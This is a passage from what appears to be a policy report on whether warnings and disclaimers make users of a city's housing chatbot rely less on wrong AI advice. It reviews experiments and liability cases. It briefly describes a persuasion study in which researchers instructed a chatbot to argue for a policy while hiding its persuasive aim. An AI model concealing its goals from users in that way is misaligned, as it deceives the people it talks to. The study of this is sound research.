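| Task and meaning of "followed" | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice followed | Appropriate reliance ratio | *p* |
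|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: switched to the suggested answer | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | 1.17 → 1.62 | 0.04 |
| Jars: moved at all towards the advice | 91% → 91% | 85% → 78% | 1.07 → 1.17 | 0.2 |
| Jars: moved more than halfway | 80% → 74% | 61% → 53% | 1.32 → 1.38 | 0.4 |
| Jars: adopted it almost completely | 47% → 39% | 32% → 21% | 1.45 → 1.91 | 0.2 |

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer group followed bad advice less often and good advice slightly more often. A deployer would want this combination, which neither of the more elaborate interventions achieved. Only the disclaimer group gained less confidence after following bad advice than after following good advice.

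The result is fragile, however. The study made 12 comparisons of this ratio, covering three interventions and four definitions of following. If no intervention had an effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still produce a *p* value below 0.05 about 46% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, because three of the definitions use the same answers about jars and the comparisons are therefore not independent. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers to the LSAT questions.

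A general disclaimer that makes people more cautious about everything could do more harm than good on questions within the assistant's scope. In the results for the jars, acceptance under the strictest definition fell by 11 percentage points for unhelpful advice and by 8 for helpful advice (the second change was not statistically significant). Helpful and unhelpful advice were about equally common in the experiment. If nine in ten answers were helpful, as a deployer would hope, the same changes would lead users to reject about one more unhelpful answer and seven more helpful ones in every 100.

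The experiment may also overstate a disclaimer's effect in ordinary use. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and Bo and colleagues note that this makes people think harder even without a warning. Most residents, by contrast, ask the housing assistant because they do not have an answer.

Bo and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a disclaimer reduced students' over-reliance on incorrect guidance in a classroom. They cite it again when they suggest working disclaimers into the conversation to make them less repetitive and predictable. A fixed disclaimer below every answer may not have the same effect.

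Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning like those in commercial chatbots. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After students chose one, they read an argument for the other, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

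The title's claim that such warnings fail is stronger than the data support. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. If the rate without the warning is 15.3%, the true rate with it could be anywhere from about 8% to 32%. The students also gave the advice much less weight than people in earlier studies of advice-taking did, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce. Kıyak and colleagues similarly suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already close to a floor. There might be more room for a warning to make a parent with no medical training cautious.

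The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so the experiment measured how often students took advice but not whether they were right to. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who did not see it. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The warning could have led some students to think more carefully without changing their decision, which would not show up in a measure of reliance alone.

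A one-line disclaimer is unlikely to protect most residents from a language model's errors, since even 20 hours of training may leave physicians vulnerable to them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those offered GPT-4o suggestions with deliberate errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered suggestions without errors. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

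### Effects on seeking professional help

A disclaimer could also work by sending people to a professional before they act. The most favourable result comes from a study of voice assistants by Bickmore and colleagues in the spring of 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Their 32 participants read medication questions aloud to simulated assistants, which replied with advice that clinicians had judged harmful. For example, when asked what someone on a blood thinner could take for a headache, the assistant listed painkillers including aspirin.

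Each participant tried four assistants, two of which added that their information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". Participants then said what they would do. They said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with the disclaimer (about 30%) and 4 of the 64 without it (about 6%).

This is a large difference. The disclaimer might work better than a footer because the assistant spoke it aloud straight after the advice, so participants could hardly miss it, and because it mentioned a doctor. But participants only said what they would do, moments after hearing a doctor mentioned, and nobody had to book or pay for an appointment.

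The disclaimer may also have had little effect on how many people would have followed the harmful advice. Across all versions, participants said they would follow it 42% of the time. Bickmore and colleagues report that participants were more likely to say this when the assistant had repeated their question correctly (33 of 64 cases) than when it had garbled the question (21 of 64). They report no comparable effect of the disclaimer. The disclaimer may mainly have redirected people who would otherwise have searched for more information themselves.

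Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked a similar question about text chatbots. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Seven of the chatbot's answers had a disclaimer and eight did not. After answers with a disclaimer, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion. After answers without one, the range was 41% to about 88%. (The figures published for the lowest of these cannot add up to 100%, so that end of the range is doubtful.)

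These ranges do not isolate the disclaimer's effect, because the exchanges also varied in accuracy and tone. To separate the three effects, the researchers would have needed eight versions of each health problem, 40 exchanges in all, to cover every combination. In the 15 they used, disclaimers appeared mostly with good advice.

| | Accurate advice | Inaccurate advice |
|---|---|---|
| With a disclaimer | 6 | 1 |
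| Without a disclaimer | 4 | 4 |

Inaccurate advice can prompt people to see a doctor even without a disclaimer. The highest figures in both groups followed inaccurate answers, including one that told a user to ignore heartburn because it was "never dangerous". Half of the answers without a disclaimer were inaccurate and would have prompted many second opinions anyway, which could hide a real benefit of the disclaimers. The disclaimers also varied in wording, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. Denecke and Gabarron acknowledge these problems and describe their findings as exploratory.

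Their results on accuracy are more informative for the city. Participants usually trusted accurate advice more, but 36% agreed that one inaccurate answer was accurate. According to that answer, someone's headache and disturbed vision were probably caused by eye strain or dehydration. People who accept such an answer have little reason to think a general disclaimer applies to it.

### Disclaimers that increase trust

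A disclaimer can also make a system seem more reliable. One of Bickmore and colleagues' participants liked the disclaimer because "real companies always have a disclaimer". Others compared it to the notices on medical websites and fitness devices and thought it made the assistant more professional. Seventeen of the 32 participants said their preferred assistant was one that used a disclaimer.

Some participants distinguished trust in the company from trust in its advice. One said the advice itself seemed more credible without the disclaimer. Another dismissed the disclaimer as a way for the company to protect itself, and a third said it stated the obvious. The same disclaimer can therefore reassure one user, warn another and mean nothing to a third, so an average across all three could show no effect.

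Henestrosa's third experiment found a similar effect in a larger sample. People who had read about either the limitations or the strengths of language models rated the AI source as more credible than people in the other conditions did. One explanation Henestrosa offers is that any detailed information about an unfamiliar technology can inspire confidence, even when it describes weaknesses. This would fit a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Henestrosa cites. When participants learned why an automated aid might make mistakes, they trusted it and relied on it more, even when they should not have.

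The evidence is mixed. In Henestrosa's second experiment, a notice about limitations lowered the source's credibility when an AI was the only author. The effects were small in both directions. But the city should not assume that a useless disclaimer is harmless, because small print on a page with the city's crest might suggest to residents that lawyers have reviewed the assistant.

### Knowing that advice comes from an AI

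If people distrusted AI advice in general, a label saying "written by AI" might be enough to make them careful. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) tested this with legal advice in *Objection Overruled!*. ChatGPT and British lawyers answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, including one from a tenant whose landlord was threatening eviction over a dog. In the first experiment, 100 people living in the UK rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9. Half of them knew whether each answer came from ChatGPT or a lawyer.

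| Author of the advice | Author hidden | Author shown |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7.23 | 7.42 |
| Lawyer | 6.74 | 7.30 |

Telling people that a language model had written the advice did not make them less willing to act on it. People who were not told who wrote the advice preferred the model's to that of lawyers, and a second experiment with 78 people gave the same result. The preference disappeared when the author was shown, mainly because the label increased people's willingness to act on the lawyers' advice more than on the model's.

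The study's design may have narrowed the difference between the two groups. Schneiders and colleagues told everyone at the start that a model had written some of the answers, so even people who saw no labels had reason to suspect that an answer came from a model. Three of the model's answers also began with words such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed only for a later experiment. Finally, rating one's confidence is different from signing an agreement.

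AI labels seem to matter more in medicine. Schneiders and colleagues cite work by Reis and colleagues, who found that people judged medical advice less reliable and less empathetic when they thought an AI was involved, even under a doctor's supervision. In the German sunscreen experiment, the 1,059 participants also clearly trusted a scientist more than a chatbot that gave the same information. They rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11, which is still well above the midpoint.

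PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* reports a study in which researchers concluded that labelling policy messages as AI-generated was unlikely to make them much less persuasive.

For the housing assistant, a label would add little because residents already know that they are using a chatbot, but they may not know how far the city vouches for its answers. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer also promotes the system, which can suppress the scepticism that the disclaimer is meant to create. If the city's website invites residents to "get trusted answers in seconds", a disclaimer in small print has to counter that message. There is also little research on how an organisation's branding affects users' judgement.

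### Repeated exposure, real stakes and field data

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. In their view, showing users which content is risky and making it practical to check would probably reduce reliance on false answers more than telling users that errors are possible.

The conclusion is reasonable, but only three of the 18 studies in the review's table tested a general warning or disclaimer. The review also describes the experiment by Bo and colleagues as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, although that experiment measured decisions and confidence, not awareness. Its summary of the experiment omits that the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance for the LSAT questions. On present evidence, it would be safer to say that a general disclaimer has an uncertain and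 probably small effect than that it has none.

Nearly all of the evidence comes from people's first few encounters with a warning. Bo and colleagues showed each participant the disclaimer at most four times, and they expect its effect to fade as users learn to ignore it. This is called *habituation*, or *alarm fatigue* when the warnings are mostly false alarms. Bickmore and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to warnings on products they know well. Some of their own participants said they would stop taking the disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time.

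Users can easily become habituated to a disclaimer that appears below every answer. With the guardrail from the earlier example, the assistant would answer up to 97,220 messages a month, of which at most 200 would be out of scope. As a warning against out-of-scope advice, the disclaimer would therefore be relevant to about one answer in 486. Most residents will use the assistant only a few times a year, but those who use other chatbots have probably learned to skip the same sentence there.

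The experiments also involved little or no risk for participants. Bo and colleagues offered a bonus of up to 26 cents, and the average participant earned 7 cents. Most of the other studies asked people to rate a text or say what they would do. Higher stakes might make a resident considering an eviction settlement more careful than these participants were. But the resident also has a deadline, may be frightened and may have nobody else to ask, which could make a confident answer harder to resist.

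The participants also differed from many of the city's residents. They included medical students, physicians and people who regularly take part in online studies. Almost all of Bickmore and colleagues' participants had adequate health literacy, and all were native English speakers. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, partly because they are more likely to see it as magical. The users who most need a warning may therefore be the least likely to think it applies to them.

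Blanchard and colleagues found that field studies of systems like the housing assistant are rare, perhaps partly because the data are slow and difficult to collect. If the city showed the disclaimer to a random half of residents, it would need about 1,560 cases of out-of-scope advice in each group to detect a fall from 50% to 45% in the share of residents who followed that advice, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. With at most 200 cases a month across both groups, this would take over 15 months. The city would also have to find out what each resident did after closing the window, which its logs do not record.

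## Choosing the wording, timing and form of a warning

The city can choose what a warning contains, when it appears and whether the resident has to do anything before reading on, so it is not limited to a fixed disclaimer under every answer. It must also account for warnings the model adds by itself, because residents will see those too.

### Warnings that models add unprompted

Two studies of medical answers seem to contradict each other. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of answers to medical questions from the 2022 model it tested, but in only 0.97% of answers from 2025 models. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) found that 97% of 908 answers collected from four models in July 2025 included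 advice to consult a medical professional.

The two teams counted different things. Sharma and colleagues looked for statements that the model is not a medical professional or is not qualified to give medical advice, and deliberately excluded sentences that only suggest seeing a doctor. Reis and colleagues used the five-point scale described earlier, which ranks referrals above disclaimers, and recorded only the highest level each answer reached. "See your GP if it gets worse" therefore does not count in the first study but counts as a referral in the second. Both results can be true if models had largely stopped describing their own limits but still told people to see a doctor.

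The size of the decline is less certain than it appears from the two percentages. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but to only 0.3% of those on medicine safety. Rates also depend heavily on the task. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found none in the answers of a November 2024 version of GPT-4o about mammograms.

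Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) provide the best counts for 2026 models in *Curbside Chatbots*. They described 19 mental health cases in the styles of a clinician, a relative and the person concerned, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. Overall, 85% of the answers recommended a professional and 11% included a disclaimer. The table shows a selection of models and their answers to the person concerned.

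| Model | Recommended a professional | Included a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 62% | 1% |

A language model counted the disclaimers and referrals, and its figures for referrals are rough. In a sample of 200 answers, it found a referral in 85%, while human coders found one in 74% and often disagreed with each other. The figures for disclaimers are more reliable.

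A deployer that relies on the model's own disclaimers could lose them by changing models, as the two Qwen models show. The share of answers recommending a professional also dropped from 95% to 66% when the same cases were written in a clinician's shorthand. A tenant who has picked up legal vocabulary from the landlord's letters could likewise be less likely to get such a recommendation, although the study included no legal questions.

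### Whether the warnings appear where the answers are dangerous

Models' advice to seek help varies with the urgency of the question. Reis and colleagues had a doctor and a psychologist rate the urgency of 227 real patient questions. All but four of the 160 answers to the most urgent questions included plain advice to see a professional. Only 15 of the 308 answers to the least urgent ones included advice to get help immediately.

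The seriousness of a question does not determine whether the answer is dangerous. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, tested whether disclaimers go with dangerous answers. They gave each model ten short descriptions of eye problems five times, then compared the share of answers that could cause harm with the share that contained a disclaimer. DeepSeek R1 showed almost no relationship between the two. ChatGPT-4o showed a weak negative one, meaning disclaimers were slightly less common where potentially harmful answers were more common.

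DeepSeek's answers on three of the problems show the mismatch. All five of its answers about dry eyes had a disclaimer, though none was harmful. All five about a scratched cornea had a disclaimer and were harmful. The five about sudden double vision were also all harmful, but none had a disclaimer. Ten problems are too few to estimate the relationship precisely, and the harm ratings were the researchers' own judgement. But a user who checked only the answers with disclaimers would have checked the harmless ones about dry eyes and missed the harmful ones about double vision. The city should therefore decide for itself where warnings appear.

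### General or specific

A specific warning names the risk in the answer on the screen. The strongest evidence for naming the risk comes from an experiment on political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

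One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated, before and during the chat. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

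The AI label made no meaningful difference, whereas revealing the instructions halved the effect. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it, but they learned little from it, since 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

This result applies to advice only indirectly. The housing assistant has no hidden aim to disclose, and an order to conceal something would make most people suspicious. The experiment also measured opinions, not decisions about a person's own affairs, and it cannot separate the effect of the stated aim from that of the concealment. The lesson most likely to apply is that a warning needs to contain something the reader does not already know. Residents may not know, for example, that the assistant has no documents about eviction cases.

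A deployer could also teach users in advance where a system tends to fail. Mozannar and colleagues tried this with exam questions and found that people who then worked with a language model answered no more accurately than before, according to *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025). Stringham and colleagues reran the study with a different measure. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each question, taught them descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and asked again.

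After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting where the model would fail. But they became worse on four subjects, apparently because they applied the descriptions to the wrong questions. On moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, they saw the same questions twice, and there was no untaught group for comparison. In any case, most residents would not sit through a lesson before asking about their benefit, so it makes more sense for the system to recognise the risky question and show the warning then.

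Stringham and colleagues also offer two measures for deciding which kinds of question deserve a specific warning:

- coverage = wrong answers of this kind / all wrong answers
- error ratio = wrong answers of this kind / right answers of this kind

Suppose staff review a sample of the assistant's answers and find 100 that are wrong. Forty of these are about eviction agreements, and another 60 answers on that subject are right. A warning about eviction agreements would have a coverage of 40% and an error ratio of 0.67. A broader warning about moving home might cover 60 of the errors, but if it also appeared on 900 correct answers, its error ratio would be only 0.07 and residents would soon learn to ignore it. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum ratio of 0.5, which means that at least one in three of the answers carrying a warning is wrong. The city could reasonably accept a lower ratio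 for advice that could lead to someone losing their home.

Denecke and Gabarron also recommend symptom-specific warnings instead of generic ones. Their survey was not designed to compare the two, so this is advice rather than a finding.

### Always or only when triggered

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adjusted to how serious the question is. That may suit a medical assistant, but for the housing assistant, a disclaimer under every answer would be relevant to only about one in 486.

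A triggered warning appears only when a check flags the message or the answer. If that check is the same guardrail that blocks out-of-scope requests, residents get no warning on the requests it misses, which is where they most need one. The city can reduce this problem by setting a lower threshold for warning than for blocking, since an unnecessary warning inconveniences a resident much less than an unnecessary refusal.

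The city could block at the middle setting and warn at the strict one. At the illustrative error rates used earlier, 100 of the 200 out-of-scope requests that get past the block each month would then carry a warning, as would 1,960 legitimate questions. About one warning in 21 would be relevant, which is still a low share but far better than one in 486.

The other 100 requests would get no warning, and residents who have seen warnings on some answers may assume that an answer without one is safe. A second trigger that works differently would help. For instance, the city could search the assistant's answers for phrases such as "you should sign" or "accept the offer".

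The case for triggered warnings rests mainly on this arithmetic and on what is known about habituation. None of the experiments described here compared a triggered warning with a constant one over months of use.

### Before or after the answer

There is little good evidence on where to place a warning. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 3.12 to 3.40, and placement had no significant effect. The measure is doubtful, however, because participants gave an average rating of 3.12 even when the passage had no disclaimer.

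Research on persuasion gives a weak reason to warn people early. The notice that halved the chatbot's effect appeared before the conversation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments, with 2,012 people in all, in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored books. Learning about this afterwards had an effect of only about five percentage points, and the vast majority of shoppers kept the book they had chosen. The two papers differ in much more than timing, but people may plausibly find it easier to discount advice before they have made up their minds.

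Some placement decisions do not need an experiment. The scope policy requires the emergency number to come first. A notice meant to keep people from asking the wrong service has to appear above the text box. For the eviction question, the referral should come before the information about benefits, because a resident who finds a useful answer in the first paragraph may close the window.

### A disclaimer or a next step

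A referral gives the resident something to do. In the voice-assistant experiment by Bickmore and colleagues, mentioning a doctor made people more likely to say they would contact a professional. The experiment did not test whether a phone number would have helped more. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, participants asked in written comments for clear next steps, such as when to seek care, but two language models analysed those comments and no human checked the analysis.

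Referrals can become routine too. If 97% of medical answers mention a doctor, readers learn almost nothing from the mention about whether their problem needs one. Reis and colleagues add that cautious referrals may send more people to health services than need them. A referral is more informative if it varies with the case and includes a service, a time limit and a reason for calling. "Call the legal-aid office before you reply to your landlord" is easier to act on than "consult a professional". It also fits only some questions, so residents won't see it under an answer about payment dates.

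The city also has to check that the service can take the calls. If nobody answers, the resident may be left with only the assistant's opinion.

### Stating uncertainty

Cautious wording is a poor substitute for a warning. Denecke and Gabarron asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how confident each of 15 chatbot answers sounded. The eight answers meant to sound confident averaged 4.9, and the seven meant to sound tentative averaged 5.0.

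Accuracy affected how confident the answers seemed more than wording did. Each of the ten accurate answers scored at least 4.8 for confidence, while each of the five inaccurate ones scored below 4.3. Participants may have found answers more confident when they already believed them. If so, adding "probably" to a plausible mistake would do little to warn them. Wording may also have mattered less because the tentative answers did not seem tentative to participants, a possibility the researchers did not rule out.

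Stating confidence as a number may work better than using an adverb such as "probably". *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow its advice when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong, though they still tended to follow wrong advice. The figure must match how often the system is right. The city could estimate one for questions about benefits by checking a sample of answers. It has no such record for eviction settlements, so "80% confident" beside a legal opinion would be made up and would probably still persuade people.

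It is more honest to state why the answer is unreliable. The city can verify a warning such as "This assistant has no information about eviction cases", and the warning doesn't require the model to estimate its own errors.

### Sources and explanations

There is better evidence for including sources. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

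| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow correct answers more and wrong answers less, which is what a deployer wants. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of this protection against wrong answers.

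Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When shown a wrong answer, participants who clicked a link reached the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. But when participants received a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised their confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

The sources in this experiment were relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader could find the mistake by opening one. The housing assistant's links lead to pages about benefits. If the assistant tells a resident to sign and cites the city's page on moving home, the link makes the advice look official, but nothing on the page would help the resident spot the error. The city should show a source only next to a statement that the source supports. For the decision about signing, it should link to the legal-aid office.

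People may not check sources even when they are available. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 people answer six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could use any website, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Some always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and little on the answer itself.

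Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm style than when it had a neutral one. The assistant can be polite about a resident's troubles, but a sympathetic opening to an answer about an eviction could reduce the caution that the warning is meant to create.

Contradictions in an explanation can also make readers more sceptical. Three of Theta's wrong explanations were inconsistent. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Deployers cannot rely on such contradictions appearing, but software that highlights them might help.

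### A combined design for older users

In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues tested several of these features together on people more like some of the city's residents than online survey workers are. They recruited 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over from community centres, clinic waiting areas and WeChat groups, and let relatives or interviewers help those who needed it. Everyone saw screenshots of a chatbot answering one question about travel or services and another about poor sleep. Half saw each answer with source labels and a short panel warning that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for their circumstances and recommending that they check authoritative sources and, where appropriate, consult a professional.

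The additions slightly raised people's intention to check the answer, from 4.41 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale. They did not significantly change people's intention to rely on it (5.03 without the additions, 4.97 with). With the additions, 42% of people opened an optional panel of source information, compared with 27% without, but this difference could be due to chance. The additions did not make the screen harder to read or understand.

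Yu and colleagues also report better "trust calibration". Their index subtracts the intention to check from the intention to rely, so it improves whenever people become more cautious, even about correct advice. The chatbot's answers were deliberately conservative, and the experiment did not compare good advice with bad, so it cannot show that people became better at telling them apart. The source labels were placeholders such as "authoritative source A", which a real service could not use. For the city, the most useful result is that a short, plain warning did not confuse older readers.

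### Requiring a pause or an action

Designers can also make people pause before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that requiring people to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance. The versions that worked best also tended to frustrate people most. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists milder measures, such as an extra click at an important decision.

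Adding a ten-second pause to all 97,220 messages that the assistant answers every month would take up 270 hours of residents' time, which is far too much. Adding it only to the 2,060 answers that carry a triggered warning would take less than six hours.

The action should also do more than delay the resident. People can tick "I understand that this is not legal advice" without reading it. Asking "Do you have to reply to your landlord by a certain date?" makes the resident think about the deadline, and the answer lets the system choose between a same-day phone line and an ordinary appointment. This kind of question has not been tested as Buçinca's was, so the city should try it on a small share of conversations first. It should never delay showing an emergency number.

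### Rewriting the housing assistant's disclaimer

The assistant's general disclaimer reads, "This assistant can make mistakes. It does not give legal or medical advice." For a resident with an eviction settlement, the city could replace it with this:

> This assistant cannot tell you whether to sign an agreement with your landlord. It has the city's housing-benefit rules but no information about eviction cases, and no lawyer has checked its answers. The legal-aid office can read the agreement with you for free. Call [number] today and tell them your deadline for deciding. If they cannot see you before then, call the tenants' helpline on [number].
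>
> Moving out may also affect your housing benefit. The rules are below.

| Generic disclaimer | New warning | Reason for the change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears under every answer | Appears when a message or answer concerns an eviction agreement | Residents see it less often, and it is more often relevant | Arithmetic and general research on habituation |
| Comes after the answer | Comes before the information about benefits | A resident who stops reading early still sees it | Weak |
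| "Can make mistakes" | No information about eviction cases, and no lawyer's check | Residents may not know this already | Indirect, from the persuasion experiment |
| "Does not give legal advice" | Cannot tell you whether to sign | The resident need not work out that the question is a legal one | Reasoning about the steps a warning must complete |
| No next step | A number, what to tell the office and a second number | The resident can act at once, even if the first service is full | Stated intentions in the voice-assistant experiment |

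The new text doesn't contain "probably" or "may be inaccurate", and it has no link to a benefits page beside the sentence about signing. It also avoids "Do not sign anything until you have spoken to a lawyer". That sentence tells the resident what to do about the agreement, which the scope policy forbids, even though it sounds like a sensible precaution. It could also harm the resident if the landlord's offer is good and expires before a lawyer is free.

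Staff should write and approve the text in advance, and the software should insert it whenever the trigger fires. If the model writes the warning instead, the same mistake that leads it to recommend signing may lead it to leave the warning out. With fixed text, a resident would still see "cannot tell you whether to sign" at the top of the screen, even if the model wrote "yes, sign it" further down. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that some residents would notice this contradiction and trust the advice less, but about 70% of their participants still agreed with wrong answers that contradicted themselves.

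## Whether a disclaimer shields the provider from liability

A general disclaimer may help the organisation that posts it in court even if experiments show that it changes few users' decisions, because courts often ask what a reasonable person would have understood. If the resident signs the eviction settlement on the assistant's advice and loses their home, the city can point to a disclaimer even if the resident never read it. How much that helps depends on the kind of claim and which country's or state's law applies. The defendant may be a deployer, such as the city, or a developer, such as OpenAI.

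| Claim | What the other side must show | What a disclaimer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misstatement | A careless, misleading statement on which the user reasonably relied, causing a loss | Make the reliance look less reasonable |
| Defamation | A false statement that damages someone's reputation | Make readers less likely to take the statement as fact |
| Product liability | A defect in a product that caused harm | Answer a complaint about missing warnings, but not one about poor design |
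| Unlicensed practice | Work that requires a licence, or a false claim to hold one | Support an argument that nobody was posing as a professional |

### Negligent misstatement

The best-known case about a deployer's chatbot began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page explaining the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but did not receive it.

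In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

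Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule appeared on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff but never produced them, so Rivers did not decide whether contract terms could have protected it.

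Blanchard and colleagues cite the case as a sign that disclosure gives an organisation only limited protection, but the decision supports a narrower conclusion. It mentions no warning that the chatbot might be wrong, so Rivers did not have to decide what effect a disclaimer would have had. The tribunal's rulings also do not bind courts. The reasoning does weaken a disclaimer that tells users to check the answer elsewhere on the same website, but it applies less to one that sends them to an independent lawyer.

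A disclaimer can defeat a claim for negligent advice. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that a bank could owe a duty of care when it gave a credit reference. The bank still won because it had given the reference "without responsibility". But both sides were businesses, and later legislation limits such notices when the other side is a consumer. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader cannot use a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and a local authority can count as a trader. A British council could not, for example, use a disclaimer to exclude its liability for injury caused by a negligent answer about a child's paracetamol dose.

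The eviction question differs from Moffatt's in ways that may help the city. Rivers based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, while the housing assistant is a free public service. A customer also has more reason to rely on an airline's chatbot about its own fares than a resident has to rely on a benefits assistant about a legal settlement. A notice such as "This assistant cannot tell you whether to sign" would strengthen the city's case more than "This assistant can make mistakes", because it covers the answer in dispute. But if the assistant then wrote "Yes, sign it", the resident's lawyer could argue that the specific answer overrode the notice.

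Even a well-worded notice doesn't settle whether the city took reasonable care. Evidence of reasonable care would have to come from the city's scope policy, guardrails and tests. A disclaimer could count against a city that had done little else, because a warning about bad legal advice shows that the city foresaw the problem.

### Defamation

Warnings helped OpenAI win a defamation case in Georgia. According to Covington's *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (2025), a journalist used ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit, and the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial on 19 May 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

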